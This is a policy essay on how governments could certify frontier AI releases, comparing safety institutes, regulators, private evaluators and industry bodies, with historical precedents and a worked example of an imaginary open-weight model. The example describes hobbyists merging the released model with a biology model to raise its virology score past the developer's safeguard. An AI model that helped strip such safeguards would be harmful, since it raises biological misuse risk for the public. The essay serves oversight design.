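Exam boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret. A certifier could likewise publish the harm it tests for, the resources it assumes an attacker has and the score that counts as failure. If part of the requirement had to be classified, congressional staff with security clearances could check that the certifier applied it equally to every developer. The White House has withheld much more than test questions, including the list of participating companies and an explanation of the framework's legal basis. The list might be commercially sensitive, but publishing either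 one wouldn't help anyone cheat on a test.

### UK AISI and the government's courtship of developers

No comparable order to stop publishing is publicly known in Britain. UK AISI has published findings on named American models, including findings embarrassing to the developer. Its conflicts of interest come mainly from being part of the government.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes investment in AI and its use in public services. On the same day in February 2025, the government announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. Five months later Kyle, as Technology Secretary, signed the memorandum with OpenAI, which also covers possible investment in data centres. In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, £22 billion of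 it from Microsoft.

There is no public evidence that a minister has ever softened a finding. But UK AISI's findings have so far caused ministers little trouble, because the institute doesn't rule on releases. If it could refuse a certificate, a minister might have to defend the refusal while asking the same company to build a data centre. The institute's good behaviour while it only reports findings is weak evidence of how it would behave with that much at stake.

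The government also wants to use AI for defence. When the institute was renamed, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed to its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the possibility that it would investigate the risks of military use, but warned against superficial checks that would give systems a "clean chit before they are ready". She also said that evaluation had to be insulated from industry partnerships.

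UK AISI's research has some financial ties to developers. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the backers of the Alignment Project, through which the institute supports outside researchers. The money doesn't pay for evaluations, so the conflict of interest is mild. A certifier should probably still decline such funding, because it would be hard to explain to a funder's competitor whose model had failed.

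People also move between developers and government. Leung came to UK AISI from OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

Such moves can lead to industry capture, in which a public body gradually comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery. Staff may go easy on a future employer, or share their former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers are realistic. They may still own shares in a company whose value depends partly on their decision. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the American administration's susceptibility to outside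 interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI.

A ban on hiring from developers would be a mistake, because they employ a large share of the people who know how to attack a model. Having recruits sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer for a few years makes more sense. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce that became the institute, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Keeping people out of decisions is harder in a small institute, where the person with the conflict may also be the only one who understands the safeguard. Rules on later employment would help too, though a long ban on joining developers would deter many good candidates.

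### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It made a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for promoting the new industry, licensing it, and protecting the public from its dangers.

In an early case, in 1956, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's own advisory committee on reactor safety reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission, which was keen to see private reactors built, issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee by law and requiring it to publish its reports. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody outside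 the plant was hurt.

Critics repeatedly objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they doubted its rules for emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

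The comparison fits CAISI better than UK AISI because CAISI's own mandate combines testing with promotion, whereas the British conflict is between an institute and the department above it. Besides opposing regulation abroad, CAISI must help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* notes. A center with that job might hesitate to announce that a leading American model was unfit for release.

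Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, neither institute can refuse a licence, so their mixed aims do less damage today than the commission's did. They would do more if legislators gave the institutes the power to certify releases without removing any of their existing duties.

Even after the commission was split, the new regulator oversaw the industry during the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1987 a House subcommittee accused the regulator of being too cosy with the industry. Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety becomes too cautious because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. A certifier of AI models could likewise refuse useful models because nobody would hold it responsible for the benefits people missed.

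The 1957 reform may be the more useful precedent. Congress left the promoting agency in charge for another 17 years, but the reform stopped it from withholding its safety advisers' reports from the public. Giving CAISI a duty to publish would be much easier than creating a new agency.

### Whether a statute would be enough

The bill that a House committee advanced in June would write CAISI's role into law. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill would also commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, perhaps into its own office within the Commerce Department. Some members of Congress have discussed the Departments of Energy, War or State as alternatives, because Commerce's mission is economic growth.

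Each of those departments would have its own conflict of interest. The Department of War wants to use advanced models, and the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A separate agency would avoid most of these conflicts, but it would lose some of the everyday contact with weapons specialists that makes a government tester valuable.

A statute that only lists CAISI's tasks would protect the center's existence more than its judgement. To protect its judgement better, the statute would have to limit the grounds for dismissing the director, require the center to publish its decisions within a fixed time, secure its funding for several years, and remove its promotional tasks.

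The first of these protections, against dismissal, is the least secure in the United States. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of a powerful consumer agency at will. That ruling might not apply to a CAISI director who only published test results, but it probably would apply to one who could block releases. Members of a commission used to be better protected. By law, the president can remove a nuclear regulatory commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving such a reason. A duty to publish seems more secure, because a court can order an agency to produce a report. The executive could still classify parts of the report, and the dispute over the testing framework shows how long that can delay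 outsiders' access.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, which judges whether the government is likely to meet its targets for the public finances, is a good British precedent. Its founding Act gives it complete discretion over how it does this and requires it to publish its forecasts. The chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. Ministers still choose the targets. An independent UK AISI could work in much the same way. Ministers would set the acceptable level of risk and answer to Parliament for it, and the institute would decide whether a model exceeds that level. A later Parliament could repeal an Act of this kind, but only after a public debate, whereas Kyle changed the institute's focus with a written statement.

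The Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal right to the information it needs, but UK AISI does not. If Parliament made the institute independent without giving it a legal right of access to models, it might rely on developers even more, because they could still refuse access and it would no longer have a minister to press them on its behalf.

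## Dividing the work between institutes, regulators and private evaluators

An institute that certified releases by itself would need a legal right of access, a far larger staff and protection from its own ministers. Legislators could require less of it by giving part of the work to other bodies. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Power and access needed | An open-weight release |
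|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute certifies alone | The institute | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | A legal ban on uncertified releases, and the final weights | Waits for the institute |
| The institute tests and a regulator decides | The regulator | Taxpayers, perhaps with fees | The same ban, and a right to the weights for the institute | Waits for the regulator |
| The institute writes requirements and test methods | Whoever applies them | Taxpayers for the writing, developers for the tests | None for the institute, but access for the testers | Waits only if a law makes the requirements binding |
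| The institute checks private evaluators | The evaluator, or an authority that acts on its report | Mostly developers | Power to license and remove evaluators, and access to their evidence | A private firm attacks the weights first, and the institute repeats some attacks |
| The institute tests published models | The developer | Taxpayers | None, because anyone can download the weights | Goes ahead, and the institute reports failures later |

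### Certifying alone, or testing for a regulator

Mike Sexton's *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory government vetting. If CAISI did the vetting and could refuse a model, that would be an example of the first arrangement. One director would be responsible for the result, and the people who ran the attacks would also make the decision, so no detail would be lost in reporting to a regulator who had never attacked a model.

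An institute that certifies models has a conflict of interest after release. It is probably the body best able to discover that a certified model is unsafe, but any such discovery would show that its own certificate was wrong, and few organisations search hard for their own mistakes. If a separate regulator approves releases, the conflict is smaller, although the institute would still have to admit that its tests had missed something.

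The regulator would need enough technical staff to question the institute's reports. Otherwise the institute would in practice make the regulator's decisions by choosing whether to report "we found no serious weakness" or "we ran out of time", and the regulator would take the blame. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must have the final authority to set and enforce standards. It recommends that Congress direct one or more agencies to penalise developers that fail to evaluate and address serious risks. That principle would still allow a body other than the enforcer to do the testing.

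A law can also require testing without giving anyone the power to approve or refuse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint of this kind. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute objects that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out.

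If CAISI has three teams and each takes six weeks per model, they can test about 26 models a year. If developers submit 44, the number estimated earlier for 11 developers, about 18 will be released untested.

If the agency misses its deadline, letting the release go ahead is a tolerable risk for a hosted model, but for open weights the safer default is to wait. A slow or hostile agency could then block any open-weight release by doing nothing, and an American court would probably object to that. A fixed deadline with one short extension, which the agency would have to justify, might be a workable compromise.

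### Writing requirements for others to apply

The third arrangement suits what the institutes already do well. Kristina Fort's 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* argues that the institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff, a government's standing and the ability to bring companies and researchers together. Fort considers three groups of countries that could do this: those that signed the Seoul Declaration, the United States and other signatories together with China, and a group open to all countries. She thinks the three could work in parallel. A group without China would leave out the government with the most influence over the leading developers of open-weight models.

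International standards commonly take about three years to write, and testing methods currently change faster than that. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is also "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and there is little agreement on which risks are most important.

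Since 1995, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, and its Canadian partner have run a related programme that certifies cryptographic modules, the software and chips that encrypt data. NIST writes the standard and accredits private laboratories. A vendor picks and pays a laboratory to test its product, and government staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. American federal agencies may use only validated modules to protect sensitive unclassified information, so vendors have a strong reason to apply.

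The programme has two weaknesses that a certifier of models would inherit. Government reviewers are a bottleneck, and some vendors have waited more than a year for them. Each certificate also covers only a particular version, so a vendor that fixes a security hole may have to choose between selling the certified version with the hole and the fixed version without a certificate.

Flaws can get through even with good standards and two layers of checking. In 2017 researchers found that a code library in widely used Infineon security chips produced keys that attackers could break. Products with the flaw had passed both NIST's programme and a separate international certification scheme. Estonia, which had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, suspended the affected certificates and let people update their cards online. The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent way to fix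 copies that people have already downloaded.

### Private evaluators, and the laws of 2026

In the fourth arrangement, private firms do most of the testing and the government oversees them. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026) gives the fullest argument for it. They see a technical deficit, because legislators and regulators struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly enough. They also see a democratic deficit, because leaving the requirements to industry lets private companies make value choices that accountable public bodies should make. They propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.

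Private evaluators can pay market salaries and hire without waiting for Congress. They can also examine more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. For open-weight models, many of those practices stop mattering once the weights are released, but an auditor who reads the training records can still confirm that the developer filtered virology out of the training data.

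Developers mostly choose whether and how to use outside assessors. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes such assessments as a way to confirm claims and supplement expertise "where appropriate". In 2026 several American states began to formalize the practice.

California went furthest in setting up a system for recognising private evaluators. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These evaluators may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Xinhua's *California enacts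 new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that the companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, saying they created a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

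SB 813 does not require developers to hire an evaluator, and the state explicitly endorses no model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, an early draft would have rewarded certification by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This is probably the right approach for open-weight models while tests of tamper resistance remain so weak, but it gives developers who release their weights little reason to seek an audit.

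Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, which Fathom, an organisation that promotes the model, welcomed. The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of whether to license evaluators, due on 1 November 2026. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Newsom also issued an executive order intended to place independent verifiers inside the leading developers, and that by late September he had named four experts to advise on it.

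The most detailed federal plan is the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It works like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses private evaluators, who must show that they are independent of the AI industry.
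2. Each very large developer retains one. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
3. The evaluator judges whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, and reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.
4. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
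5. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, then for renewable periods of 90 days.

The bill would create a procedure that the Commerce Department lacked in June 2026, when it improvised with export controls. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and a developer could challenge it in court.

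It also sets a test for acceptable risk, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The principle is reasonable but almost useless as a pass mark, because two honest evaluators could both apply it correctly and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance that a model helps to start an epidemic.

One promising clause in the bill lists releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a fresh look at catastrophic risk. But the bill leaves a large gap, because a developer doesn't need an evaluator's approval before publishing the weights. The revenue threshold also suits open-weight developers poorly, since a company that gives its best model away may never earn $5 billion. Amazon and Meta would meet both financial thresholds, but Moonshot and Z.ai quite possibly wouldn't. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against a smaller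 developer if its model used enough computing.

### An industry body under supervision

In the Lawfare article *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) doubts that the government can supervise private evaluators without repeating their work, because officials would need their own tests to know whether an evaluator's results are valid. Thomas prefers a single industry body that every leading developer must join, under an agency that approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

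Thomas bases his proposal on FINRA, which governs more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, and it can fine its members or expel them from the business. Thomas would give the same role to the Frontier Model Forum. In his example, a model that scores above a threshold on a biological-risk test must go through further tests, and poor results block its release. If the developer ignores the rules, the forum can suspend the model, and if the forum does nothing, the agency supervising it can sue. That agency would be new and could draw on CAISI's expertise, but CAISI would keep its existing job.

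CEPA suggests something similar, based on the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because the grid's standards were voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

One strength of Thomas's plan is that a developer that spends months on safety would no longer lose customers to a rival that skips the work, because both would face the same rules. He accepts that the industry could capture the body, but replies that companies already influence policy through lobbying the public can't see. He also thinks established firms have less to gain from rules that keep out newcomers, since a leading model already costs billions.

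That last reply is weak for open-weight models. Most of the forum's members earn their AI revenue from hosted services, and a free model of nearly the same quality directly threatens that revenue. They would be writing release rules for their cheapest competitors. A strict rule might be justified, but outsiders would have good reason to suspect the members' motives. The Chinese developers would have no seat on the board and little reason to obey.

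Even people who favour private governance want governments to oversee it. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance can do some things governments can't, but cannot replace what only governments can do. Aviation shows what happens when a government has formal oversight but too few staff to carry it out.

### How delegation failed at Boeing

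The FAA has long let manufacturers do part of its certification work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing employs engineers who check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, it had delegated approval of 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of roughly 40 oversaw them.

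MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed it to act only at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not updated all the certification documents to reflect these changes, and that the FAA staff responsible did not fully understand the system. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and bad readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

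Boeing's deception about pilot training made things worse, but the oversight was also flawed. The FAA had no reliable way to notice that a system it had already delegated had become more dangerous. The engineers who acted for the FAA also worked for managers who had to meet a schedule. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later made public, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

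The FAA then missed a chance to correct the mistake. After the Lion Air crash, it estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready.

Delegation can be reasonable. The FAA could never hire enough specialists to check every part of every airliner, and American airlines had no major fatal crash between 2009 and 2025 under this system. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, companies may not interfere with them, and the agency can't delegate certain critical safety assessments until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

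A licensed AI evaluator would be more independent than a Boeing engineer because it would be a separate company, but the developer would still choose and pay it. The AI counterpart to the MCAS change is a developer publishing a different model from the one that was tested. If the hashes of the two models' files don't match, the evaluator should have to start again.

### How much checking would be enough

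Thomas is right that supervision means repeating some tests, but an institute may not have to repeat them all. Suppose that an evaluator could gain $g$ in future business by passing a bad model. The institute re-tests a random share $s$ of the models that evaluators pass, and a re-test exposes a bad one with probability $d$. If exposure costs the evaluator a licence worth $W$, leniency doesn't pay as long as

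$$s\,d\,W > g.$$

If the gain is $2 million, the licence is worth $20 million and a re-test has a 50% chance of finding the problem, the institute has to re-test more than 20% of the models. For 44 models a year, that means nine re-tests, which would cost $6.75 million at $750,000 each. Even CAISI could nearly afford that now, whereas certifying all 44 would cost $33 million at the same low rate.

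The saving depends on the government's threat to take away the licence, which it may be unwilling to carry out. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after signing off Enron's books, as proof that one scandal can destroy an auditor. But its collapse left only four large accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction that might have left three. If only two or three firms can test a leading AI model, $W$ may be close to zero whatever the law provides. The House bill at least requires a yearly report on how many evaluators there are and how independent they remain.

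Random checks also deter dishonesty better than they catch honest errors. With these figures, an institute would catch only one honest mistake in ten. That may be enough for hosted models, which developers can fix after release. The institute should repeat the most important attacks on every open-weight model before release, and check the others at random.

### Testing models after publication

The fifth arrangement resembles how the United States regulates cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without approval from anyone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail.

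An institute can do the same with open-weight models, except that they can't be recalled. Its report could still lead hosting sites to remove a model, companies to avoid it and governments to prepare for its misuse. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated only 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Of the five arrangements, only this one works on a foreign developer that ignores British and American law, so it is needed alongside any of the others.

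### One open-weight release under two arrangements

Larch, an imaginary American developer large enough to fall under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, wants to publish the weights of Model N. Larch has filtered virology out of the training data and claims that nobody with $1,000 of computing and public texts can raise the model's score on a virology test above 40%. The table shows how the release would proceed under the second arrangement and then under the House bill, with a licensed private evaluator.

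| Date | The institute tests and a regulator decides | A licensed evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larch applies to the regulator. It gives the institute the final weights and a list of what it filtered out. | Larch tells the evaluator it already employs that it plans to publish the weights. |
| 28 April | The institute reports a highest score of 34%. It adds that it did not try merging Model N with another model. | The evaluator sends its half-yearly report to Larch and the Under Secretary, with the same result and the same gap. |
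| 3 May | The regulator approves the release and publishes its reasons. | Larch decides to go ahead. It doesn't need anyone's permission. |
| 10 May | Larch publishes the weights. | Larch publishes the weights with its own risk report. |
| 10 June | Hobbyists merge Model N with a biology model for $600, reach 62% and post the result. | The same happens. |
| 12 June | The institute reproduces the attack and tells the regulator. | The evaluator reproduces the attack and concludes that its April finding no longer holds. |
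| Afterwards | The regulator suspends its approval, and Larch has to stop distributing the model. | The evaluator has until 19 June to report this, and Larch has three weeks after that to send the government its response. |

In the first version, the public can read the regulator's reasons a week before the weights come out, and an outside researcher might point out that merging is an obvious attack. In the second version, Larch has 30 days to publish a summary of the April report, so the summary may not appear until 28 May, by which time thousands of people will have the model. The bill doesn't require Larch to publish the evaluator's June report.

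The timetable is shorter in an emergency. If the evaluator decides on 12 June that the merged model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary by 15 June, and the Secretary can issue a provisional order the same day. But the evaluator would have to judge the risk from a score on a virology test, probably without access to the secret knowledge of weapons needed to judge how much a score of 62% matters. The bill gives an institute no part in this process, although one could help interpret the score.

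Under the first arrangement, responsibility is fairly easy to trace. The institute disclosed that it had not tested merging, and the regulator approved the release anyway, so the regulator has to explain that decision to legislators. If the institute had left the gap out of its report, the institute would be at fault. The two bodies will probably blame each other at first, but the written report should show which one is responsible.

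Under the bill, Larch made the decision and is liable for it, to the extent that a court will hold a developer liable for what strangers do with its weights. The evaluator is almost immune from lawsuits. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an evaluator that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. However, the Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The main exception is for evaluators that identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious evaluator would therefore list every weakness it could imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

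A Commerce Department order against Model N would also cover modified versions, including the merged one. But it would bind only Larch, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. The hobbyists who downloaded the weights in May and worked alone would probably be free to keep sharing their version. The regulator in the first arrangement would have no more power over them than the Commerce Department.
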